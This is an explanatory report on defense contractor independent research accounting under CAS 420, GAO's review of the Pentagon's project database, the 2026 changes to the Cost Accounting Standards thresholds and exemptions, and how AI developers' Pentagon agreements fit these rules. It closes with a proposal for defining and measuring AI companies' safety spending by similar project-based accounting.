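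DCAA will now perform some audits of compliance with the Cost Accounting Standards mainly on request, a change that matters more for CAS 420. Checks on how a company allocates its research costs may then depend more on whether a contracting officer suspects a problem, or on what auditors notice while examining the company's rates and actual costs.

DCAA narrowed its work further on August 20, 2026, after the Cost Accounting Standards Board rescinded four standards, which did not include CAS 420. Redstone GCI's *DCAA Eliminates CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411 Compliance Audits* reports that DCAA told its auditors to stop planning separate audits of those standards and to cancel any under way unless they knew of a risk. Auditors must also compare proposed rates with earlier submissions, because differences may show that a company has changed its accounting without disclosing it. For segment A, such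 a change could be a decision to start charging design work to research.

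## What the project records reveal and whether reimbursement changes what firms research

For its 2020 study, GAO used the DTIC database to examine how ambitious contractors' projects were and whether they matched the Pentagon's technology priorities. Cost audits don't cover either subject. GAO also found that some of the records contained little information.

### What GAO found in the projects

The Pentagon used its 2018 National Defense Strategy to choose ten technologies for investment, including hypersonics, directed energy, quantum science and artificial intelligence. GAO compared these priorities with all 2,242 projects in the database that contractors had completed in fiscal year 2018. Based on the project descriptions, it judged that 38 percent of the projects fit one of the ten.

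Neither the Pentagon nor the contractors wanted a complete match. The contractors pointed out that the Army had its own priorities, such as long-range missiles and new combat vehicles, which the list of ten didn't reflect. A company that wanted Army contracts in those areas had to do research for them. Much of the other 62 percent may therefore have been useful to the armed forces.

The 38 percent is also poor evidence that the Pentagon influenced what companies studied. GAO concluded that industry had "responded" to the 2018 strategy's priorities, but companies had probably begun many of these projects before the strategy came out that January. GAO looked at only one year, so it couldn't tell whether the share had risen.

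GAO assessed how ambitious the projects were by reviewing a random sample of 444 from the 13,679 that contractors completed between fiscal years 2014 and 2018. Two reviewers classified each project separately and then agreed on an answer, with help from GAO's scientists and engineers. Incremental projects were lower-risk efforts meant for a near-term product, while disruptive projects had a higher risk of failure but might produce a breakthrough in the long term.

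| Type of project | Share of sample | Likely range for all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 67% | 63–71% |
| Disruptive | 14% | 11–17% |
| Not classifiable | 19% | 16–23% |

The ranges account for sampling error, but not for the projects that the reviewers couldn't classify, mostly because the descriptions had too little detail. If all of those projects were disruptive, the disruptive share would be about 33 percent.

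GAO also sorted the sample by the four areas of independent research. Development made up 41 percent, applied research 29 percent, concept studies 15 percent and basic research 3 percent. The remaining projects fit none of the four areas or had too little information to classify. None of the 88 sampled projects from 2017 was basic research.

An earlier GAO study found that innovative commercial companies generally spent about 80 percent of their research money on incremental work and 20 percent on disruptive work. Defense contractors appear more cautious, but the comparison doesn't establish much of a difference, because the commercial figures are shares of money and the defense figures are shares of projects. The disruptive share of defense projects also rises to about 17 percent if the unclassifiable projects are left out.

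GAO interviewed ten contractors that together received more than half of the Pentagon's reimbursements in 2018. They described balancing near-term profit with long-term growth. They said they had to meet the Pentagon's existing needs to stay profitable, while many of its priority technologies would take years to mature.

### Projects that cost one dollar

GAO counted projects because it couldn't use the database's cost figures. Many completed projects were listed with an estimated cost of $1, and companies didn't have to enter a project's final cost. GAO considered collecting the data directly from contractors but decided this would be much harder and slower.

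A brief concept study and a large prototype therefore count equally in GAO's results. GAO seems to have overlooked this in its conclusions, where it wrote that industry had invested almost 40 percent of its independent research funding in the priority technologies. Its analysis supports that figure only as a share of projects.

Without reliable cost figures for each project, changes over time are also hard to interpret. Contractors completed 3,403 projects in fiscal year 2014 and 2,242 in 2018, a fall of about a third. Over the same period, the Pentagon's reimbursements rose from $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion. Companies may have moved to fewer, larger projects or become slower to mark projects as complete.

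Reimbursement doesn't depend on the $1 entries, so they don't mean that the government paid the wrong amount. That may also be why they were so common.

The descriptions were also uneven. Contractors told GAO this was partly because they had to leave out classified information and trade secrets, and DTIC officials sympathized.

### Who searched the database

The Air Force made 56 percent of the searches in 2019, and most of those came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which used the database to choose projects to discuss at its meetings with contractors. DCAA made 21 percent, DCMA 18 percent, and the Army 3 percent. The Navy hardly used the database. These figures leave out more than 320,000 searches by DTIC staff, who were looking up entries that contractors wanted to correct.

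The laboratory and the two oversight agencies therefore accounted for about 85 percent of the searches. GAO examined four Pentagon technology strategies, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and the Pentagon's central research office, and found no evidence that the planners had used the database or considered contractors' independent research. Officials from the central office, the Army and the Navy confirmed that they didn't review this research when developing their strategies.

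A 1999 Pentagon directive required officials to consider contractors' independent research when they planned and budgeted for the department's own, and to review summaries of it. Neither requirement appears in the version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy for Oversight of Independent Research and Development (IR&D)* (2014). A senior official couldn't give GAO specific reasons for the change and disputed that the Pentagon had dropped the requirement. The official said the department had instead gained a wider view of contractors' research by making companies file project summaries, which raised submissions from under 1,000 a year to between 5,000 and 7,000.

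More filings probably made a review harder because there was more to read. The database also lacked the labels a planner would need. It linked projects to groups of Pentagon specialists called communities of interest, but artificial intelligence had no community of its own. Companies did not have to record which of the four areas a project belonged to, or whether it was incremental or disruptive.

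The Pentagon planned to spend almost $7.5 billion in fiscal year 2020 on artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy and hypersonics. GAO was concerned that the Pentagon might pay for work contractors were already doing, or miss gaps they had left.

Contractors had several objections to adding more fields:

- They would need more staff time to fill them in.
- They doubted that the Pentagon would use the information for planning, and suspected that it would go to auditors instead.
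- New requirements might interfere with their freedom to choose projects.
- The Pentagon would first have to define "incremental" and "disruptive" clearly.

DCAA and DCMA together made 39 percent of the searches, which gives some support to the suspicion about auditing. The objection about independence is weaker, because labeling a finished project doesn't determine what a company studies next. Still, a company might choose differently if it knew that officials were counting how many projects matched their priorities.

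### What happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its instruction to require an annual review of contractors' projects. It also recommended that DTIC decide whether to collect four more items: each project's link to the priorities, its research area, whether it was incremental or disruptive, and its actual cost at completion. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

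DTIC met with database users in December 2020 and recommended updating the fields to cover all four subjects. The acting research director endorsed the changes in June 2021, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. But GAO had asked DTIC only to assess the fields and reach a decision, so the closure doesn't show that companies now report final costs or that the $1 entries have stopped.

The annual review has made less progress. In March 2022, officials had a draft instruction and expected to finish it that June. In January 2023 they moved the date to December 2023, and in July they said they would start reviewing the instruction the following week. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. In early September 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, showed no replacement for the 2014 instruction, which was last changed on July 9, 2020, about two months before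 GAO published its study.

### What the public can see

The public can't search the project database, but it can see industry totals. A Pentagon web page titled *Independent Research and Development and Bid and Proposal Costs* offered DCAA's summaries of major contractors' costs, arranged by decade back to the 1980s. The summaries could be slow to appear, and those for 2013 and 2014 were published in April 2016, according to the page. Nor can anyone use an industry total to confirm what a single company claims to have spent.

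Companies publish their own research figures in their financial statements. *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) explains that both these figures and official government statistics count independent research as "company-funded." Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, obtained DCAA's figures for individual contractors from an officer at the agency.

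If segment A were a whole company, it could report its full $28 million spending pool to shareholders as company-funded research, even though $24.5 million of that is allocated to its defense contracts and the government directly reimburses $17.5 million. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things.

A large contractor's published figure can also differ from the government's records because it covers the whole company, including commercial divisions that may charge nothing to the Pentagon. Another reason is that the published figure follows financial-reporting rules, while the research pools follow the Cost Accounting Standards. Reconciling the two would require the company's accounts for each segment, which are open to auditors but not to shareholders.

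According to Lichtenberg's totals, the contractors spent $4.97 billion on independent research in 1986. The ceilings they had negotiated with the Pentagon allowed $3.52 billion of that, and the Pentagon reimbursed $2.16 billion, or 43 percent of what they spent.

Contractors and the Pentagon can therefore both claim the same money as their own investment. *New DOD Rule Supports Independent Research, Development* (Pellerin, 2012), a Pentagon news article, describes independent research as "a contractor's own investment" and then says the Defense Department invests about $4 billion a year in it. Adding the companies' published figures to the Pentagon's reimbursements would count part of the research twice.

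### Whether reimbursement adds research

None of these records shows what companies would have done without the money. Suppose segment A would spend $20 million on research without reimbursement, but spends $28 million because the government reimburses $17.5 million. The government then pays $17.5 million for $8 million of additional research. If the company would have spent $28 million anyway, the payment adds no research, though it improves the company's finances.

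Economists tried to estimate this effect in the late 1980s, when most large contractors still had ceilings on what they could recover. The ceilings made the effect harder to estimate, because nearly all of the contractors in Lichtenberg's data spent more than their ceilings. Another dollar of research brought them no more reimbursement that year, so they appeared to have no financial reason to do more.

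Lichtenberg argued that they did have a reason, because the Pentagon considered past spending when it negotiated new ceilings. He used DCAA data on about 275 contractors for 1985 and 1986 to estimate how each contractor's ceiling depended on its spending and ceiling the year before. A contractor that permanently raised its research spending by 10 percent could expect its ceiling to rise by about 2 percent the next year and 7.5 percent in the long run.

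To convert this into a subsidy rate, Lichtenberg adjusted for the fact that ceilings were about 71 percent of research spending and defense made up about 69 percent of sales. An extra $1 million of research a year would eventually raise the ceiling by about $530,000, and the Pentagon would pay about $369,000 of that, a long-run subsidy of about 37 percent. For comparison, he cites an estimate that the federal tax credit for research was worth only 7 to 8 percent.

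This calculation estimates what companies stood to gain. Lichtenberg acknowledged that it didn't measure how much research they added, because he would have needed to know how strongly companies respond when research becomes cheaper. He noted that private research equaled 9.3 percent of government sales and 1.7 percent of other sales, and thought the subsidy was partly responsible for the difference. But defense companies also do research to win large contracts, so the difference can't be attributed to reimbursement alone.

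In the RAND Corporation's study for Congress, *The Defense Department's support of industry's independent research and development (IR&D)*, Alexander, Hill and Bodilly (1989) tried to measure how companies' IR&D spending responded to the Pentagon's maximum payment, using data on about 70 firms from 1969 to 1985. Their model has one equation for how the maximum payment responded to a company's spending and another for how the company's spending responded to the maximum payment. They estimated the two together because each affects the other.

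*How DoD Policy Affects Private Expenditure on Independent Research and Development* (Camm 1989), a companion paper by a RAND economist, converts their results into dollars. An extra dollar of reimbursement was associated with 70 cents of additional research in the first year and $2.20 in the long run. These amounts include the reimbursed dollar, so by this estimate companies spent 30 cents less of their own money in the first year but $1.20 more in the long run.

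Camm also reviewed a 1988 draft by John Brock of the US Air Force Academy, who studied 37 firms from 1963 to 1981. About 45 percent of the firms were within their ceilings, so reimbursement directly lowered the cost of those firms' next research project. Camm calculated from Brock's results that an extra dollar of reimbursement added between 43 and 71 cents of research in the first year.

| | Firms and years | Long-run subsidy on added research | Research added per extra dollar of reimbursement |
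|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | About 275 contractors, 1985–86 | 37% | Not estimated |
| Alexander and colleagues | About 70 firms, 1969–85 | 23% | $0.70 in first year, $2.20 in long run |
| Brock | 37 firms, 1963–81 | Not estimated | $0.43–$0.71 in first year |

Camm found that the first-year figures, though similar, were inconsistent. Brock's covers companies within their ceilings, while RAND's covers all companies. For both to be right, companies above their ceilings would have to respond at least as strongly as the others, even though their incentive was weaker and more distant.

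Camm tested whether the RAND estimate was plausible. In his example, the Pentagon slightly increases how much research it counts toward the ceilings. The change would apply to all the research companies were already doing, so it would cost the Pentagon about $246 million. But it would make new research only slightly more attractive, so companies would add about $11 million of it, or roughly 5 cents for each extra dollar the Pentagon spent. The RAND estimate was 14 times as large.

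Camm's possible explanations included a spurious correlation in the RAND data and research managers using government money to persuade their finance departments to give them more. Each study had other weaknesses. Lichtenberg modeled the Pentagon's behavior but not the companies' response to it, and Brock measured defense's share of sales for whole firms although the Pentagon negotiated with their divisions. Camm concluded that policymakers couldn't use the studies to predict how a rule change would affect research.

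His caution seems right, especially about the $2.20 estimate, the only one in which reimbursement adds more research than it costs. That estimate comes from the model whose mechanism he couldn't explain.

### What the old estimates mean under the present rules

Contractors no longer negotiate ceilings, so Lichtenberg's 37 percent doesn't describe their incentives today. They are closer to the companies in Brock's data that were within their ceilings. Segment A pays about 38 cents of each additional research dollar, and its cost-type contracts cover the rest.

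If the government's share rises by one percentage point, the company's cost per dollar of research falls by about 2.7 percent. Brock's results imply that a 1 percent fall in cost raises research by 0.2 to 0.35 percent. At 0.3 percent, segment A would add about $224,000 of research to its $28 million. The government would pay about $420,000 more, mostly because the higher share would also apply to research the company was already doing. Each extra dollar of reimbursement would add about 53 cents of research.

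This example depends on data from as far back as 1963 and omits effects that take more than a year. It still shows that a subsidy on all research tends to be an expensive way to get more of it, because the additional research exceeds the additional payment only if the company responds strongly.

Later research on defense spending is more encouraging but addresses a different policy. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), the economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that each dollar of government-funded defense research led to another 52 cents of private research. The government-funded part is mainly contracted research. A company might follow it with its own research because it has learned something useful or hopes for a production contract, and neither reason depends on overhead reimbursement.

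The hope of winning contracts may be a stronger incentive than reimbursement. *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* (Lichtenberg 1986) compared companies' research spending with their federal contracts over time and estimated that government procurement accounted for about 30 percent of private industrial research in 1984. If companies do research mainly to show that they can perform the next contract, they would probably continue much of it with less reimbursement. But official statistics counted independent research as private, so that 30 percent included some research that the Pentagon was already partly reimbursing.

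There is less evidence about whether reimbursement changes the kind of research companies do. Lichtenberg argued in 1988 that it makes military research cheaper relative to civilian research, and that it could even reduce civilian research if engineers were scarce. Under CAS 420, though, the government reimburses the same share of the cost of a segment's civilian and military projects, so reimbursement favors both kinds of research in segments that do a lot of defense work.

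The government also reimburses the same share of a routine upgrade as of a possible breakthrough, so reimbursement doesn't directly favor ambitious projects. It does reduce what a company loses when a project fails, which might make managers more willing to take risks. GAO found that 14 percent of projects were disruptive, but this doesn't show whether reimbursement encourages risk-taking, because nobody knows what the figure would be without it.

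## Which companies and contracts the rules reach, including AI developers

Most of the projects in the DTIC database come from a few dozen established defense contractors, partly because the rules on independent research don't cover many other companies. The rules come in three sets, and a company can be subject to one without the others.

| Rules | What they control | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
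| Cost Accounting Standards, including CAS 420 | How a company measures its costs and divides them among contracts | Negotiated contracts above a dollar threshold, with exemptions |
| Cost principles, in Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation | Which costs the government will pay | Contracts that pay actual costs, and prices negotiated from cost estimates |
| DTIC reporting rule, in the Pentagon's supplement | Which projects a company must describe to the Pentagon | Major contractors |

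### How CAS 420 applies to companies outside the Standards

Suppose a software company's only government work is a $20 million cost-type contract with the Navy. The contract is too small to be covered by the Cost Accounting Standards, but it is subject to the cost principles, and section 31.205-18 of those principles incorporates most of CAS 420. The company must still collect its research costs by project, add overhead and leave out general and administrative expense.

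All of CAS 420 applies except the two paragraphs that tie a company's allocation bases to CAS 403 and CAS 410. The company instead uses its existing base for general and administrative expense, and the contracting officer can approve another if the result is unfair. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Notice on Principles and Other Matters to Guide Conformance* (2020) notes that the cost principles require generally accepted accounting principles for other accounting questions the Standards don't address.

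Raising the threshold for the Standards therefore weakens enforcement of CAS 420 but doesn't end its use. A contract under the Standards includes a clause that makes the company repay any increased cost, with interest, if it breaks a standard or applies its accounting practices inconsistently. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Conformance of CAS to GAAP* (2019) explains that this repayment can cover past years, including some whose overhead rates the government and the company have already settled. The clause doesn't cover violations of ordinary accounting principles. For those, the government might recover money only on contracts whose price varies with cost, and only for current and future years.

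### The thresholds and standards that changed in 2026

The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, signed on December 18, 2025, raised the thresholds for the Standards. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), a final rule published on September 1, 2026, put the new figures into the Board's regulations and took effect 30 days later.

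The Standards now apply only to negotiated contracts above $35 million. The previous threshold was $2.5 million, although contracts below $7.5 million were exempt until a company won one of at least that size. Full coverage, which includes CAS 420, now starts when a business unit receives $100 million in covered awards, up from $50 million. Below that level, a company with a covered contract has modified coverage and must follow only four standards, which deal mostly with consistency and unallowable costs.

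For example, a company that wins one $60 million cost-type contract a year used to have full coverage. It now has modified coverage, and CAS 420 applies to its research only through the cost principles.

The full-coverage threshold had not changed since 2000, and inflation alone would have brought it to about $92 million, according to the Cost Accounting Standards Board's March proposal for the same rule. The Board used contract data for fiscal years 2020 through 2024 to estimate the effects:

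- Raising the full-coverage threshold to $100 million reduces the number of fully covered entities from 773 to 564, but the value of their contracts falls only from $1.22 trillion to $1.21 trillion.
- Raising the basic threshold to $35 million removes about 60 percent of covered business segments and keeps more than 90 percent of the covered dollars.

The 564 remaining entities average about $2.1 billion in contracts over the five years, so the Standards still cover the companies that do most of the research the Pentagon reimburses. The counts are approximate because the Board treated each government registration number as one segment, and companies told it the two don't always match. Its data also left out subcontracts, for which the government has few central records.

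The act gave the Board 180 days to issue regulations, a deadline that passed in mid-June. According to CohnReznick, the new thresholds apply to contracts signed after June 30. But Redstone GCI complained in *DoD Class Deviation Raises Full CAS and Disclosure Thresholds to $100 Million* that the Pentagon had adopted only the $100 million threshold and was waiting for the Board before applying the $35 million one.

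A company that had full coverage only because of the old threshold can move its existing contracts to modified coverage at the start of its next fiscal year if it has no unresolved violations. For a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year, that means January 2027.

Some contracts let the government place orders over time. When several companies hold such a contract, the Board now applies the threshold to each order. When one company holds it, the Board applies the threshold to the contract's ceiling from the day of the award, even if the orders never come close to that amount. Industry objected, but the Board found that orders on nearly 65 percent of the single-company contracts awarded in 2020 had reached at least 90 percent of the original ceiling.

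Full coverage also now involves only 14 of the original 19 standards, after two rescission rules from the Cost Accounting Standards Board. The July rule, which took effect in August, removed 68 of the 72 requirements in four standards, according to ExecutiveGov, and moved the rest to CAS 405, according to Crowell & Moring. The September rule removed 12 of the 16 requirements in CAS 407 and moved the rest to CAS 418, according to the Board. These changes affect research costs only indirectly. For instance, depreciation on laboratory equipment enters a project's cost through overhead, and companies now calculate most of it under ordinary accounting principles.

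### Whether the Board plans to change CAS 420

The Board has announced no plan to rescind or revise CAS 420. The agenda that the Cost Accounting Standards Board (2026) published in March lists the remaining standards that it might replace with ordinary accounting principles. These were CAS 407, which it has since rescinded, and two standards on deferred compensation and insurance. The agenda covers meetings only through March, so a later project is possible.

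CAS 420 would be hard to remove, partly because ordinary accounting principles offer no substitute for its allocation rules. The Board's 2020 principles allow it to drop a standard when the Federal Acquisition Regulation already protects the government, but the regulation relies on the text of CAS 420 for research costs. If the Board rescinded the standard, someone would have to copy its contents into the regulation. The Board has promised to avoid moving requirements in this way, because companies told it that they would gain nothing if the same burden were moved to another rule.

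### The exemption for nontraditional contractors

Section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 act limits CAS 420 more than the new thresholds do, because it exempts "nontraditional defense contractors" from the cost principles on Pentagon work. A company is nontraditional if it isn't performing a Pentagon contract with full coverage under the Standards and hasn't performed one in the past year. Every small business also qualifies, according to Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025).

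If the software company with the $20 million Navy contract is nontraditional, section 31.205-18 no longer applies to it. The company is not bound by the definition of independent research, the rules of CAS 420 or the general tests of whether a cost is allowable, unless the Navy writes similar terms into the contract. It is also exempt from providing certified cost data and from the Pentagon's requirements for accounting and estimating systems.

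Section 1826 doesn't mention the DTIC reporting rule. But that rule works by making the cost of an unreported project unallowable, so it is unclear what effect it has on a contract where the cost principles don't apply.

The main argument for the exemption is that it will attract commercial companies. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, many companies limit the kind and amount of government business they accept to avoid these accounting rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee raised a similar concern in 2015, that the Standards favored incumbent contractors and kept out commercial and small companies.

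The argument is plausible, since a company that sells mostly to the public would have to change its accounting for one customer. But there is little evidence of how much business the rules deter. The Board asked for estimates of the savings from its higher thresholds, and none of the nine sets of comments it received included figures.

The argument against the exemption is that the government will know less about what it is paying for. This matters least for a product that several companies sell at a competitive price. It matters more when there is only one supplier, and most on a cost-type contract, where the government needs a rule for deciding which costs to pay. Haynes Boone asks whether the tests that a cost be reasonable, allocable and allowable will disappear from such contracts or whether auditors will try to apply them anyway. Section 31.205-18 also stops a company from charging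 its research pool for work that another contract requires. Without it, the government would have found the Newport News tanker dispute much harder to win.

The Pentagon can waive the exemption in whole or in part. Haynes Boone, writing just before the act became law, thought the Pentagon might use waivers to scale back the exemption. In *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Crowell expects waivers to be rare, because each requires a determination by the head of the contracting activity and a notice to Congress. Crowell's prediction seems more likely, at least for small contracts, where few officials would think the paperwork worthwhile.

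Doubling the threshold for full coverage also lets more companies qualify for the exemption, because the definition of a nontraditional contractor depends on full coverage. A company that moves to modified coverage in January 2027 could become nontraditional a year later, and the cost principles would then stop applying to its new Pentagon contracts. The Board's estimates imply that 209 entities will lose full coverage, but many of them may be divisions of large contractors that have fully covered contracts elsewhere and so wouldn't qualify.

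The exemption does not cover contracts with civilian agencies. If the software company did the same work for NASA under a cost-type contract, the cost principles and most of CAS 420 would apply.

### Where AI developers stand

In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers of large AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic announced its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement," and the Pentagon's notice described OpenAI's as a fixed-amount agreement of the same type. Google and xAI received theirs from the same office for similar work, probably on similar terms.

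An other transaction agreement is binding but isn't a procurement contract, so the Cost Accounting Standards and the Federal Acquisition Regulation don't apply to it unless it includes some of their terms. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the Pentagon also has no cost claim to audit at the end of the year.

The legal form of the agreement makes a large difference at this size. If the Pentagon had used an ordinary contract with one company for custom AI work ordered over time, a $200 million ceiling would be twice today's threshold for full coverage, even if the Pentagon ordered only $20 million of work.

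Prototype agreements are temporary, so the type of contract used for later purchases matters more. If the Pentagon buys access to a model that the developer also sells to businesses, that access will probably qualify as a commercial product or service. Commercial purchases are exempt from the Standards at any price (Venable, *Final Rule Ends Years-Long Debate on How to Apply the CAS*, 2026). Since the 2026 changes, the commercial part of a contract can be exempt even if the rest is custom work.

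Congress has made this route more likely. Before the Pentagon buys something that isn't commercial, an official must now determine in writing that no suitable commercial product exists.

The nontraditional exemption would help a developer when it does custom work under an ordinary contract. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI probably qualify, since other transaction agreements and commercial sales don't count as fully covered contracts. Google's status is harder to judge from outside because it has many more lines of government business, and a single fully covered Pentagon contract could disqualify it.

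AI developers could still come under CAS 420. Suppose one signs a $150 million cost-type contract to build a model for military use only. The contract isn't commercial and exceeds the threshold for full coverage. Section 1826 exempts nontraditional companies from the cost principles but not from the Standards, so CAS 420 would apply directly. Performing the contract would also end the developer's nontraditional status, so the cost principles would apply to its later Pentagon contracts. It is less clear whether they would also apply to the $150 million contract. The head of the Pentagon could waive the Standards for a contract this large, but only in exceptional circumstances and when the Pentagon's needs required it.

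Such a contract could be lucrative. Suppose the developer spends $4 billion a year on its own research and $8 billion fulfilling its contracts and other sales, including $150 million on work for the Pentagon. Its research rate would be 50 percent, so it would charge the contract another $75 million for research, nearly seven times the amount that makes a company a major contractor. As a major contractor, it would have to describe its projects to DTIC and open its research accounts to DCAA.

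A developer that wants the Pentagon to help pay for its research can avoid these rules by selling at a fixed commercial price that includes the same $75 million. The Pentagon would pay the same amount without learning anything about the projects. Most AI developers have good reason to prefer this arrangement, especially if they consider the size and direction of their research trade secrets.

Defense contracts may already cover some of AI developers' research costs indirectly. If an established contractor buys access to an AI model and its engineers use the model on an independent research project, the fee becomes part of that project's cost. CAS 420 determines how much of the fee each of the contractor's customers bears, and DCAA can check that the contractor paid it. Neither the contractor's records nor the audit would show how much of the fee went to the AI developer's own research.

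## Defining and measuring AI safety spending by the same method

An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon at a commercial price can account for its research, including safety research, however it likes. AI safety spending here means what a developer spends to find, reduce or contain the harms of its systems, though people disagree about which spending counts. Companies and researchers have given percentages for it, but these measure different things, so nobody can use them to compare two companies or to check whether one kept a promise.

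### Percentages without a common measure

The best-known promise is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and dedicated to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." (Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.)

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

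One source said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. If the base is fixed, the share also falls as the company's compute grows. If a company's compute doubles every year and it sets aside 20 percent of its first-year compute each year, that amount is only 2.5 percent of its compute by the fourth year. At 5 percent a year, it is about 0.6 percent.

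OpenAI also pledged the compute to a problem rather than to a team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources described what one team received. Their accounts are good evidence that the team was short of compute, but they don't show how much OpenAI devoted to the problem as a whole. The company didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) asks major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It calls this comparable to the funding for capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. But a company that spent a third on safety and the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on capabilities, so the two amounts can be comparable only if some research belongs to neither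 category.

The newest company figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026. Three news reports described the figure in three ways:

- Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, wrote that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 percent in research carried out by AI itself.
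- Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring," which is a much narrower activity.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* took the 12 percent to be the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds.

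Reuters and Bloomberg both describe the 12 percent as a safety figure, and the Reuters account is the most detailed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds that the 6 percent is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

The 6 percent is also hard to convert into dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Six percent of $5.93 billion would be about $356 million, or 4 percent of the $8.95 billion total. The conversion is rough because July falls outside the half-year and not all internal use is research.

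Outsiders have counted publications instead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted companies' papers by subject and found nine on safety evaluations, three on honest AI and none on the safety of several AI systems acting together. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used an AI model to classify companies' blog posts. A reader pointed out that the count seemed to miss posts Anthropic had published only on its separate alignment research site. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of spending, because one paper may need a few hours of chip time while another needs a training run costing millions.

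Some researchers want a required minimum for safety spending. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, would have companies devote about 5 percent of their compute to safety research at first and perhaps 25 percent later. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no amount, as Gan points out. None of these proposals borrows from defense contract accounting. The comparison with CAS 420 below is original analysis and uses an invented budget.

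### A definition and its exclusions

An auditor can tell whether research is independent by checking whether a customer asked for it in a contract. An AI developer usually does safety research on its own initiative, so the auditor has to determine why the developer did the work instead of relying on a contract.

A definition of AI safety spending can follow the form of the defense rule, which lists the areas that count and those that are excluded. It also needs a test of purpose, which has to be invented. The nearest defense equivalent is the chief executive's determination, and an executive who wants to announce a high safety share has the same reason to be generous about what counts.

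Researchers already disagree about what counts as AI safety work. Bengio and colleagues include work to reduce bias and to defend society against attacks that use AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers only the development of systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and treats fixing systems already in use as a separate topic. A company that spends heavily on catching misuse of its products could therefore report much more safety spending under a broad definition than under a narrow one. Any definition should probably exclude lobbying, publicity about safety and the ordinary testing that makes a product work.

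Suppose a developer has a research budget of $1 billion. It spends $20 million on safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do dangerous things, and $15 million on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. It spends $80 million on post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of data, and $60 million on security.

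| Item | Budget | Narrow definition | Half of post-training added | All four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Interpretability | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Post-training | $80 million | – | $40 million | $80 million |
| Security | $60 million | – | – | $60 million |
| All else | $825 million | – | – | – |
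| **Safety spending** | | **$35 million** | **$75 million** | **$175 million** |
| **Share of budget** | | **3.5%** | **7.5%** | **17.5%** |

The company does the same work in every column, but the highest share is five times the lowest. None reaches the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked for, which would be about $333 million.

The denominator needs a definition too. If the company spends another $500 million on serving customers and counts that in the total, the narrow share falls from 3.5 to 2.3 percent. OpenAI's pledge and the AI Futures Project's minimum are shares of all compute, while Bengio and colleagues refer to research budgets, and Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute.

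A developer could avoid much of the argument over what counts as safety spending by publishing each item on its own line. Readers could then decide for themselves whether to include security in the total.

### Projects, people and chips

CAS 420's requirement to collect costs by project would work almost unchanged for AI safety spending. If OpenAI had kept a list of the projects it counted toward its 20 percent commitment, with their costs, it could have answered Kahn's sources by showing how much compute other teams had contributed.

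The developer would need a rule for what counts as a project, because AI researchers can run a small experiment in an afternoon and a separate account for each one would be impractical. As under CAS 420, the developer could combine the smallest efforts, as long as it kept safety and capability work apart. Each entry should state the project's purpose before the work begins, because it is easy to find a safety benefit afterward. The entries would also have to match the company's accounts, or they could end up like the one-dollar projects in the Pentagon's database.

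Charging staff pay to projects is familiar accounting. A researcher who spends three days a week on interpretability and two on making models faster charges 60 percent of her pay to the first and 40 percent to the second. This is harder now because people do less of the work than they used to. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent's cost is the compute it uses, and to charge that cost to a project, the company needs to know which project the agent was working on.

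A company can charge compute to projects by the hour, much as a defense contractor charges projects for materials that engineers draw from a storeroom. But the necessary records may not exist. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for selling shares to the public, in which the company wrote that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." A developer that tracks only total compute would have to require a project code on every job. That seems feasible, since software already assigns jobs to chips, but old jobs without codes would be hard to classify.

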